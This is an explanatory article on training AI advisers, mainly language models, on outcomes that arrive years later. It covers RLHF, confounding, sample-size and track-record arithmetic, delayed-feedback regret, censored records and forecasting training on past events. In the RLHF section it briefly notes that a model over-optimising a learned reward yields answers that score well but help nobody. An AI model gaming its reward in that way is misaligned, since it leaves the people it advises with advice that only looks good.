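# Training AI advisers on outcomes that arrive years later

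## What training an adviser on outcomes involves

An AI adviser is a system, today usually a large language model, that recommends what to do. It might recommend a treatment to a patient, a tax change to a ministry, or a career move to someone out of work. Whoever receives the advice is the advisee. Developers train the system with a training signal, a score or label that makes some of the model's answers more likely in future and others less likely. The signal can come from people who read the advice and judge it, or from the outcome, the late result that matters to the advisee, such as whether the patient is alive five years on. Training on outcomes is appealing because nobody has to judge the advice, but it is hard because outcomes take years to arrive, have many causes besides the advice, and never show what would have happened with different advice.

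### How language models learn to advise today

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a language model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Anthropic's system card for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as sources. Such text includes a lot of advice, from oncology guidelines to careers columns and forum threads, and a model that predicts it well can produce similar advice. After pretraining alone, the model's careers advice resembles what people who write about careers tend to recommend.

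The second stage uses human ratings. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual recipe. Developers first tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. People then compare answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a separate model, the reward model, which gives a higher number to the answer that people would probably pick. That number is the reward: in reinforcement learning generally, a reward is the quantity that the training tries to make as large as possible. The language model then generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, training looks for the model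 with the highest average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × (distance from the starting model)

where *r* is the reward and *β* sets how tightly the developers hold the model near its starting point. They need the second term because a learned reward is only an approximation, and a model that chases it too far ends up with answers that score well and help nobody.

In this set-up an episode consists of one question and one answer, and the formula includes nothing that happens afterwards. The ratings don't certify that an answer is correct either. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. A rater can compare two pieces of careers advice that would both leave the advisee worse off and still produce a usable label.

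Some training already uses no raters. Where a program can check an answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, developers use the result as the reward. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through it to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) applies the idea to forecasting by training on events whose outcomes are now known. One could call all of this outcome training in which the wait is very short or already over, but no program can check careers advice.

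### Errors that people share

Both imitation and ratings tie the adviser to human judgement. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call a rating given before any consequences "human prejudgement". They argue that such ratings limit a model's performance because it cannot discover strategies that its raters underrate. They see a similar limit in imitation. A model that learned physics from the experts of a thousand years ago would have reasoned about it in theistic terms, and more text from the same experts would not have helped. People needed experiments to move beyond such ways of thinking.

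A model that only imitates people can still outperform every one of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. If many people answer the same question and each makes different mistakes, the most common answer is often right, and a model can be set to give it. If people write mostly about what they know, the model can learn law from lawyers and medicine from doctors. It can also combine facts that no single person knew all of, for instance when one counsellor knows what a course teaches and another knows what local employers want.

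Imitation cannot average away a mistake that everybody makes. Suppose careers counsellors generally believe, wrongly, that a certificate is better than a job offer. The most common answer in the training text will then be wrong, and raters who share the belief will mark the right answer down when the model produces it. The model may still learn the right answer if a few specialists know better and write enough about it, but a mistake common to writers and raters will survive both stages of training. Earnings records could expose the mistake, since earnings do not depend on what counsellors believe about certificates.

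The argument for training on outcomes therefore applies only to shared errors, not to human error in general. But shared errors are likely to last in slow fields, because a counsellor seldom hears what became of a client nine years later and so has little evidence for correcting a mistaken belief.

### Late claims, conditional claims and advice

"This fund will beat the index over ten years" is a factual claim, and the only obstacle to checking it is the ten-year wait. Anyone can then look up the result, which is the same whether or not an ordinary investor bought the fund.

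The claim "you will earn more if you retrain" compares two futures, at most one of which will happen, so waiting can't show whether it was true. If the advisee retrains and does well, we learn what they earned with retraining but not what they would have earned without it. The weaker claim "if you retrain, you will earn at least $30,000 a year" can be checked for everyone who retrains. But a model could get thousands of these weaker claims right without being able to predict whether retraining helps, simply by identifying people who would have earned well anyway. Anyone judging an adviser's track record needs to know which kind of claim was scored.

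The advice "you should retrain" depends on both a conditional claim and the advisee's aims. Two people may have identical prospects with and without a course, but one needs this month's rent while the other wants a trade that will still suit them at fifty. The right advice for each is different, and no earnings record, however long, would show this difference in aims. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, which is mainly about the psychological effects of chatbots, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) ask developers who train for long-run benefit to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what horizon and by which values. A developer who uses total earnings over nine years as the reward has chosen to optimise the advisee's own welfare over nine years, measured in money, and to count a dollar in the ninth year the same as a dollar in the first. That may be sensible, but it is the developer's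 choice and does not follow from the data.

Silver and Sutton suggest a way to let aims vary between users. The user states a goal, a learned function picks the measurements that fit it, and the user's reported satisfaction corrects the function over time. The system therefore ultimately depends on a human rating again, though one that can take results into account.

### A course or the first job offered

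An employment office might use an AI adviser for people out of work. Each job seeker has a job offer, often not a very good one, and a place on a training course that lasts some months. The adviser recommends one or the other. The outcome is the job seeker's work and earnings over the next nine years. The advising rule is what the adviser recommends to each kind of job seeker, and the developers want the rule that leads to the best outcomes on average.

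Real programmes have faced this choice. In the 1980s California ran Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a scheme to help welfare recipients find work. *The Informativeness of Combined Experimental and Observational Data under Dynamic Selection* (2024) recounts that the Riverside site urged people to accept any available job, while other sites gave priority to training. Its data cover employment, earnings and aid over nine years. Even with such data, someone must decide what counts as the outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) takes employment in the final year as its main target. The rule that does best on that target may not do best on total earnings over all nine years, because a training course reduces earnings at the start and raises them, if at all, towards the end.

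The outcome of advice that the office gives today will arrive in nine years. By then the developers will have replaced the model several times, and the course may have closed. This feedback lag, the time between giving advice and observing its outcome, also prevents reinforcement learning from proceeding as it normally does. For problems that a program can check, Lambert describes training that repeats the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, sampling new answers and scoring them immediately. A hundred such rounds with job seekers, one after another, would take nine hundred years. Lags of several years are ordinary in the fields where people most want advice. The table uses customary horizons for medicine and investment, GAIN's nine years for public policy, and, for careers, the ten years for which *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) followed some workers' earnings after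 they enrolled.

| Field | Example of advice | Outcome | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Operate on a tumour or treat it with drugs | Survival | 5 years, longer for slow-growing cancers |
| Public policy | Put job search or training first in a welfare programme | Employment, earnings and receipt of aid | About 9 years |
| Careers | Return to education after losing a job | Earnings and employment | Up to 10 years |
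| Investment | Buy a managed fund or an index fund | Return after fees, compared with the index | 10 years or more |

**Other causes.** Over nine years a job seeker may fall ill, move city, marry, or live through a recession, and any of these can affect earnings more than one recommendation did. Denton and colleagues raise the same problem for chatbots generally, since users are exposed to so many other influences that a late effect is hard to attribute to the model. Causes unrelated to the advice tend to cancel out over enough cases. The remaining problem is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the advice and the outcome and so creates a link between them. Suppose that taking the course instead of the job raises everyone's nine-year earnings by $10,000: from $300,000 to $310,000 for people with recent work experience, and from $200,000 to $210,000 for people without it. Suppose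 also that the office has, quite reasonably, sent 80 out of 100 inexperienced people to the course but only 20 out of 100 experienced people. The course group then averages $230,000 and the job group $280,000. A model trained on those averages would learn to advise against a course that helps everyone who takes it, and more records of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

**The unseen alternative.** Each job seeker has two potential outcomes, the earnings that would follow the course and the earnings that would follow the job. The effect of the choice on that person is the difference between the two. The office sees only one of them. The other is the counterfactual outcome, what would have happened to the same person under different advice, and it is missing from every row of the record. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, because the reward *r*(*x*, *y*) must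 have a value for any answer *y* that the model tries, and here it has a value only for the answer somebody gave at the time. A randomised trial solves part of the problem. If a coin toss decides who goes on the course, experience, motivation and everything else will be spread about evenly between the groups, so the average difference in earnings estimates the average effect. In the example above, the course group would average about $260,000 and the job group about $250,000, which recovers the true $10,000. The trial takes nine years, however, and still does not reveal the effect on any one person.

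Because the outcome takes years to arrive, a developer will look for a proxy, something available sooner that can stand in for it: whether the job seeker is in work after six months, whether they finished the course, or how an experienced counsellor rates the advice. No practical scheme is likely to manage without proxies. In this example, however, the obvious one, employment at six months, is biased against the course, because people on a course are in class and not at work. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives this reason for low early earnings among trainees in Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. An adviser trained on this proxy would learn to tell nearly everyone to take the job, regardless of the effect on earnings in the ninth year. Even the signals that Silver and Sutton offer as grounded in the world, such as resting heart rate for health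 advice or exam results for language teaching, are mostly early measurements of this sort. They are facts, but somebody still had to judge that they were the right ones to use. A developer who picks course completion as the proxy assumes that completing courses leads to better careers, and nine years of earnings data might have shown that assumption to be wrong.

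## Working out how many years and cases the outcome needs

Before settling for a proxy, a developer can calculate whether the outcome itself would give a usable training signal. This depends mainly on how much the advice changes the outcome compared with how much the outcome varies for other reasons. If the other reasons matter far more, the developer needs a great many cases or years, and in some fields nobody has enough of either.

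### How many job seekers

The training course in the earlier example raised earnings by $10,000 over nine years, or a little over $1,000 a year, which we round to an effect of *δ* = $1,000. We assume that job seekers' average yearly earnings over the nine years vary with a standard deviation of *σ* = $20,000. The office randomly assigns *n* people to the course and *n* to the job, then compares the two groups' average earnings. The averages will differ somewhat by chance alone. The typical size of that difference, the standard error, is *σ*√(2/*n*), which shrinks as *n* grows.

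By convention, researchers accept a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. They also want a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting an effect that exists. For that, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. This gives

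*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*n*)

and therefore

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *σ*²/*δ*² ≈ 15.7 *σ*²/*δ*²

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* sets out the same derivation. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, rounded the 15.7 up to 16 so that statisticians could do the calculation in their heads. For the job seekers, *σ*/*δ* is 20, so the office needs 15.7 × 20², or about 6,300, people in each arm. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many.

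A training signal can meet a lower standard than a published trial. About 570 people per arm are enough to give developers an 80% chance of picking the better arm. But reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons between single answers, and a single comparison of outcomes provides very little information here. If earnings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who took the course earns more than a randomly chosen person from the other arm only 51.4% of the time.

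| Effect on yearly earnings | People needed per arm | How often a random course-taker out-earns a random job-taker |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 25,100 | 50.7% |
| $1,000 | 6,300 | 51.4% |
| $2,000 | 1,600 | 52.8% |
| $5,000 | 250 | 57.0% |

These figures are for one question about one kind of person. An advising rule has to tell different people different things, so it needs enough cases for each kind of job seeker. *Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) evaluated the Job Corps training programme with 15,400 people across both arms, and found in nine years of tax records that the earnings gains lasted only for the oldest participants. *National Job Corps Study* (Schochet, 2018) found that after twenty years, people who had joined at 20 to 24 were about 4.2 percentage points more likely to be in work than their controls, while those who had joined at 16 to 19 showed no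 lasting effect. For a yes-or-no outcome *σ*² is at most 0.25, so detecting 4.2 points takes up to 2,200 people per arm in the older group alone. Confirming that the effect differs between two groups takes even more people. With the job seekers' figures, detecting a $1,000 difference between the two effects would take about 50,000 people.

Developers can reduce the noise by predicting part of it. If earlier earnings and schooling account for half the variance in later earnings, adjusting for them halves the number of people needed. The rest of the variance comes from things nobody knew at the start, including what the job seekers decided later.

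In medicine the outcome is often a rare event, and the number of events then matters more than the number of patients. Columbia University gives a rule of thumb that a trial needs about 50 events in the control arm to detect a halving of risk. If 8% of control patients have a heart attack within five years, the trial needs about 625 patients per arm. Following them for longer would capture more heart attacks, so a trial with a longer feedback lag can sometimes use fewer patients.

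Even when outcomes arrive quickly, they can be very noisy relative to the effect being measured, as they are in advertising. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The standard deviation of individual customers' spending was commonly ten times the mean. By Lehr's formula, detecting a 5% rise in spending would then take 640,000 people per arm. The median confidence interval for a campaign's return was more than 100 percentage points wide, and Lewis and Rao concluded that an informative experiment could easily require over 10 million person-weeks. It may be infeasible to measure the effect of advice that only slightly changes an outcome this noisy.

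### How long a track record

If an investment adviser's million clients all hold the same fund, they all get the same return, so the adviser has one case. The adviser can collect more evidence on that fund only by waiting.

Suppose the fund really does beat its index by 2% a year on average, and the yearly gap between fund and index has a standard deviation of 10%, which investors call the tracking error. The ratio of the two, 0.2, is the information ratio. The *t*-statistic, meaning the average edge divided by its standard error, equals this ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years, as Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, explains. So

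years needed ≈ (*t* / information ratio)² = (2 / 0.2)² = 100

After a century, a fund this good would have about an even chance of passing the usual test. For an 80% chance, it would need 196 years. Checking returns monthly instead of yearly doesn't help, because the average edge per month shrinks faster than the noise per month. In a similar example from the economist Kenneth French, relayed by the trading blog Price Action Lab, an edge of 5% a year with 20% volatility takes 64 years to show.

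Finance has an unusually full record of professional judgement scored by outcomes, with thousands of funds and decades of monthly returns. Researchers measure each fund's alpha, its average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar risks, and try to estimate how much of it is luck. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, simulated 10,000 histories of American equity funds in which no manager had any skill, and compared the spread of results with the real one for 1984 to 2006. After costs, few funds did well enough to suggest that their managers had enough skill to cover their fees. When the costs in expense ratios were added back, there were more very good and very bad results than luck would produce, consistent with true alphas that varied between funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. The large number of funds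 let Fama and French put that figure between 0.75% and 1.75%, but they could not identify the skilled managers, whom they describe as hidden among the rest.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many such managers there were. If a fund has no alpha, its *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme by luck, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Funds with real alpha should cluster near 0. They therefore counted the funds with high *p*-values, assumed that these all had zero alpha, and extrapolated to the whole range. Among 2,076 funds between 1975 and 2006, they estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha after costs, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha. The last share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also give a hypothetical example in which 2% of funds are skilled, 5.6%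 pass a test for good performance and 3.75% pass by luck, so two thirds of the funds that pass have no skill. A developer who tests hundreds of recommendations and reinforces those with the best records will have the same problem.

But funds with a modest alpha and a short history often have high *p*-values too, and the method counts them as having zero alpha. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with known alphas and found that the method misclassified 65% of those with an alpha of plus or minus 2% a year. Adding more funds did not reduce the errors. Longer histories reduced them slowly, and even two hundred years of data might not be enough. Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019), in a reply also called *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, extended the data to 2018 and got the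 misclassification rate for a 2% alpha down to 32%. The test Fama and French used has a similar weakness. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, planted skilled funds in simulated data and found that this test tended to miss them, while a rival test by Kosowski and colleagues found skill where there was none. Harvey and Liu's corrected versions gave an answer between the two.

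After more than thirty years of data on thousands of funds, researchers still disagree about how many managers have skill. Failing to find an effect in data this noisy is weak evidence that the advice made no difference. The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, measured skill as the dollars a fund extracts from the market. They found an average of about $3.2 million a year, with differences between funds that lasted as long as ten years. On this measure, a manager can be very skilled even if fees leave clients no better off than in an index fund. The return after fees is more relevant for an adviser to those clients, and skill has been hardest to find on that measure.

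### What the wait itself costs

The office can advise many people at once, so cases with nine-year outcomes can run in parallel. If it enrols all 12,600 job seekers within a year, it will have every nine-year result by the end of the tenth year.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what delay costs in general. In their set-up a learner chooses an option for each new case, and the result arrives some time later. They measure performance by regret, which is how much worse the learner does in total than if it had always chosen the single best option. For a stable world they proved that

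regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ *Δᵢ* × *Gᵢ*

Here *Δᵢ* is how much worse option *i* is than the best one, per case, and *Gᵢ* is the expected maximum number of cases given option *i* that are awaiting results at once. An office that advises 1,000 people a year never has more than about 9,000 results outstanding. If the wrong advice costs each person $10,000 over nine years, the delay adds at most $90 million in lost earnings. That is a real loss to people who needed advice before anybody knew which option was better, but it doesn't grow if the office stays open another fifty years.

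The algorithm behind this result keeps a queue of outcomes for each option and feeds them to an ordinary learner designed for immediate feedback. When the learner needs an outcome for an option whose queue is empty, the algorithm keeps recommending that option until one arrives. This works because, in a stable world, any outcome for an option is as informative as any other. The proof therefore assumes that each option's outcomes come independently from one unchanging distribution, and that the delay is unrelated to the outcome. It also treats all cases as alike, so an office with ten kinds of job seeker would have to run the algorithm separately for each kind.

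The second assumption often fails in medicine. When the outcome is five-year survival, a death can be recorded as soon as it happens, but survival can't be confirmed until five years have passed. A system that learns from results as they come in will learn only from deaths at first, and those will arrive soonest for whichever treatment it has recommended most.

Without the first assumption, delay increases regret much more. Joulani and colleagues also considered a world in which outcomes may follow any pattern, even one designed to mislead the learner. Their method runs a separate learner for every outstanding result, so each sees only a small share of the cases. If regret would normally grow with the square root of the number of cases, 9,000 outstanding results multiply the bound by about 95. In later work, delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds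 Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best achievable regret in such a world as on the order of √(*TK*) + √*D*, for *T* cases, *K* options and a total delay of *D* summed over all the cases. With a fixed lag, four times as many cases still double the added term. Labour-market outcomes aren't designed to mislead the learner, so the true effect of delay in the job seekers' case should lie between these bounds.

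In a stable world, noise is usually a worse problem than lag. The office only has to wait out the lag once, even if it is twice as long, but it needs four times as many people if the spread of earnings doubles.

### When the model has gone but the record remains

If developers replace the model every four months, they will go through 27 models before the first nine-year results arrive. According to an article from NYU Stern, investors should be able to learn more about future performance from the track record of an unchanging algorithm than from a human manager's, because the algorithm will keep doing the same thing. An AI adviser loses this advantage each time its developers retrain it.

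The record of a single case stays useful for longer. It contains a situation, a piece of advice and an outcome, such as a job seeker's history, the advice to take a course, and what the job seeker earned after taking it. None of this depends on which model gave the advice, or whether a model gave it at all, so developers can use the record to train any later model that might face a similar choice.

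The world the record describes can change. The course may now teach different skills, or local employers may want different ones. Suppose the course's effect on yearly earnings falls by only $40 for each later year of entry. Records from people who entered nine years ago then overstate its present effect by $360, about the same as the standard error from 6,300 people per arm. Adding more people would shrink the standard error but not the $360 overstatement. The twenty-year Job Corps findings are an extreme case. Schochet reported them in 2018, but they describe people who applied between late 1994 and early 1996, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. A ministry deciding on a training scheme in 2018 could learn a lot from them about young people and training, but less about what a course would be worth in the labour market of the 2020s.

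Investment advice can become less useful as more people follow it. Barras and colleagues estimated that the share of skilled funds fell from 14.4% in early 1990 to 0.6% in late 2006. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor found in *Scale and Skill in Active Management* that managers had become more skilled, but the industry had also grown, and more money invested in the same opportunities made it harder for each fund to beat the market. Careers advice could lose value in the same way if one adviser sent a large part of a region's job seekers on the same course, and the records would show what the course was worth when few people took it.

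### People whose results are missing

At any moment most of the office's records are incomplete, because some people joined too recently to have a nine-year result and others have moved away or stopped answering letters. Researchers who study the theory of delayed feedback often avoid this problem. *Risk-averse learning with delayed feedback* (2024) notes that some work assumes that all feedback arrives before the end, or that any later feedback is negligible. In a three-year project with nine-year outcomes, all the feedback arrives after the project ends.

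Dropping incomplete records can badly distort the result. Suppose 100 patients start a treatment and 10 die in the first year. Of the 90 survivors, 40 joined only a year ago, so their second-year outcomes aren't known yet. The other 50 have a second year of follow-up, in which 5 die. If the researchers drop the 40 recent patients, they have 15 deaths among 60 people and a two-year survival of 75%. If they count the 40 as survivors, they get 85%. Both figures are wrong, because in the first case the researchers keep all the early deaths but discard patients who were alive when last seen, and in the second they assume that none of the 40 will die in their second year.

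Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such records, uses each person's data for as long as they are followed. In the first year 90 of 100 people survived, and in the second year 45 of the 50 still being followed survived, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of two-year survival is 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. Developers can use the same idea to train a model before the outcome is complete, by having it predict, for each year, the chance that a patient alive at the start of the year will die before it ends. A patient followed for three years supplies three labels, and the model's predictions about later years for that patient are not scored.

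This works only if the people who drop out of the data would have fared like those who remain. That is plausible for patients who simply joined late, as long as the treatment hasn't changed, but much less so for patients too ill to attend or job seekers who leave the state for something better. Fama and French measured such a difference in fund data. Before 1984, about 15% of the funds in the standard American database reported only yearly returns, and these funds earned 5.29% a year less on average than those that reported monthly. Studies that used only monthly reports therefore made the average fund look 0.65% a year better than it was. Harvey and Liu point out that requiring a long history has a similar effect, because it excludes funds that close early. Their own correction lets them keep funds with as few as 12 monthly returns.

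The best remedy is to collect outcomes without depending on the advisee's cooperation. The Job Corps researchers surveyed participants for four years and then relied on tax records, which cover people who would never have returned a questionnaire. But neither tax records nor any statistical method can supply nine-year outcomes for a course that opened three years ago, so a developer who wants a nine-year result today has to start with people who received their advice at least nine years ago.

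## Training on cases whose results are already known

Developers can train a model on old cases by having it forecast the results without seeing them. They choose a past date, hide everything written after it, ask the model what will happen next, and score the answer against what did happen. Because the results are already known, a model can work through thousands of cases in a few days. So far developers have mostly used this method to train forecasters, models that assign probabilities to events. It works for outcomes that arrive within weeks or months, but outcomes that take ten years are much harder to use.

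### Hiding the future from the model

*Future-as-Label* describes how developers at a company called Lightning Rod Labs built such cases from news articles. They collected articles published up to a chosen date, and an automated pipeline used them to generate yes-or-no questions about events whose outcome would become clear only later. The developers threw out any article with a missing or ambiguous publication date, since it might reveal the result.

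The model being trained, the forecaster, receives the question and the earlier articles, reasons in writing, and ends with a probability. A second model, the resolver, searches later articles to find out whether the event happened. The resolver never sees the forecasts and does not change during training, so the forecaster can't raise its score by tailoring its answers to the resolver, as it could with a human rater. The resolver sometimes gets an outcome wrong, which adds noise to the scores.

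If the model gives the event a probability *p*, it scores ln *p* when the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) when it doesn't. This is the log score. A perfect forecast scores 0, and confident mistakes cost a great deal: a forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen scores −4.6. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating its true belief. If the event really has probability *q*, the average score is

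*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* = *q*, so the average score is highest there.

The model makes several forecasts of each event (four in *Future-as-Label*), and the developers subtract the group's average score from each forecast's score. The difference is the forecast's advantage. An algorithm called GRPO then makes the reasoning behind forecasts with a positive advantage more likely, and the reasoning behind those with a negative advantage less likely. Because each forecast is compared only with others of the same event, an easy question does not by itself give a forecast a positive advantage.

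### One result and a hundred results

Suppose an event is 70% likely given the available news, and the four forecasts are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average score is −0.590 if the event happens and −1.139 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage over 100 such events, of which 70 happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | +0.485 | −1.164 | −0.01 |
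| 0.7 | −0.357 | +0.233 | −0.065 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.103 | +0.446 | +0.06 |
| 0.3 | −1.204 | −0.614 | +0.782 | −0.20 |

When the event happens, training pushes the model hardest towards 0.9, although 0.7 was the right forecast. A single result cannot correct this. Over 100 such events, though, the forecast of 0.9 gains 0.485 about seventy times and loses 1.164 about thirty times, for a small net loss, and 0.7 scores best. Developers therefore need many events and small updates, so that no one result moves the model far.

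The usual form of GRPO upsets this balance because it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the scores vary more when the event doesn't happen (a standard deviation of 0.74 against 0.41), so the division multiplies the reward for forecasting 0.9 by about 2.4 but the penalty by only about 1.4. The average advantage of forecasting 0.9 rises to +0.35, nearly level with +0.37 for 0.7. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested the effect on 10,000 simulated questions with known probabilities. With the division, forecasts went to the extremes and missed the true frequencies by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 without it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, found the same problem with real events. With the division, 39.3% of their model's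 forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%.

Some developers instead train on the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. It is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the penalty for a single bad forecast is at most 1.

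### Results, from the next day to eight months

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before the market's scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They then added 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the trained model's forecasts, each combined from seven attempts, had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

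*Future-as-Label* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,120 questions. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. A Qwen3 model seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211. The improvement is large, though the starting score was hardly better than always answering 50%.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, on questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. One language model wrote about 745,000 candidate questions from 248,000 news articles, and a second filtered them down to 52,183. On questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than a model with 120 billion parameters. When the Brier score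 was the only reward, the model being trained answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after Qwen3's release in April 2025, because its developers had not published a cutoff date for its training data. *Future-as-Label* reports that all its training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but its training forecasts date from July 2024 to January 2025 and its test forecasts start in February 2025. Some of the outcomes may therefore have been in Qwen3's training text. The model's weak score before forecasting training suggests that it was recalling little, although that training could have taught it to make better use of what it remembered.

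Work from later in 2026 mostly lets the model look for its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search the web and read pages before forecasting events 7 to 90 days away. It scored 0.254, where lower is better, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Answering 50% every time would have beaten both models with a score of 0.250, on questions the researchers had chosen because the betting market was undecided. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast each event at several dates before it resolved, so that one outcome could be used to score several forecasts. The model improved partly by finding better evidence and partly by turning the evidence into better probabilities.

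Company filings are a useful source of questions with longer horizons. American public companies must list the risks they face, and their later filings show which ones materialised. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) turned these lists into 6,109 questions. One asked, as of November 8, 2024, whether the betting company DraftKings would disclose by June 30, 2025 that a change in state law had forced it to stop operating in some state. On the test questions, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 0.238, worse than the 0.224 achieved by always predicting the average frequency. After training, the model scored 0.198, about the same as GPT-5.

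| Work | Training questions | Time from forecast to outcome | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | Days to several weeks | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 | At least a month after the latest article supplied | Competitive with models over ten times larger |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days | Average calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points |
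| Ye and colleagues | 1,028, each at several dates | Forecast dates all within seven months | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale for several options that runs to 2 |
| Turtel and colleagues, company filings | 5,609 | Up to nearly eight months | Brier score from 0.238 to 0.198 |

Many training questions cover much shorter periods. The sample question in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for this kind of training, is about a football match the next day. Mantic's roughly 10,000 questions all fall between August 2024 and December 2025, so none can span a year and a half. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on questions reaching to 2028, but because nobody knows the answers yet, they could only check whether its probabilities were consistent with one another. None of these results settles whether skill learned on questions spanning weeks carries over to questions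 spanning years.

### Why ten years is much harder

The events must come after the model's training data, or the model may recall them. This is easy to arrange for events a month away. But nine-year earnings records that end in 2026 come from people who were advised in 2017, so the model would need training text that stops in 2017. If the text runs to 2022, it already covers more than half of the nine years. A model whose text stops in 2026 can't train on fresh ten-year outcomes until 2036. Chandak and colleagues point out that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value for the same reason, because newer models' training data comes to include the events.

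This matters for job seekers even though their individual earnings never appear on the web. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that later events affect both the outcome and what people write, so training text can carry information about an outcome it never mentions. For example, a current model could forecast a bad 2020 for someone who took a restaurant job in 2017, because its training text describes the pandemic. Training would reward the model for using knowledge that no adviser had in 2017, and the model will have no such knowledge when someone asks in 2026 about the next nine years.

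Telling the model to ignore what came later isn't a reliable fix. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such prompts fail especially when the later knowledge bears only indirectly on the question, as the pandemic does here. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably tell which period each piece of their knowledge dates from.

The alternative is a model that was never trained on the later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a set of models trained on Polish from before 1918 and lists several others with old cutoffs. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has twelve versions with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. A version with a cutoff in 2016 or 2017 would suit the job seekers' records, but the TiMaGPT models are only as big as the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. Other models have much earlier cutoffs. *Time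 Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model with 7 billion parameters and notes how little historical text there is to train on. One could test such models on outcomes decades later, but they would have no information about today's occupations or treatments.

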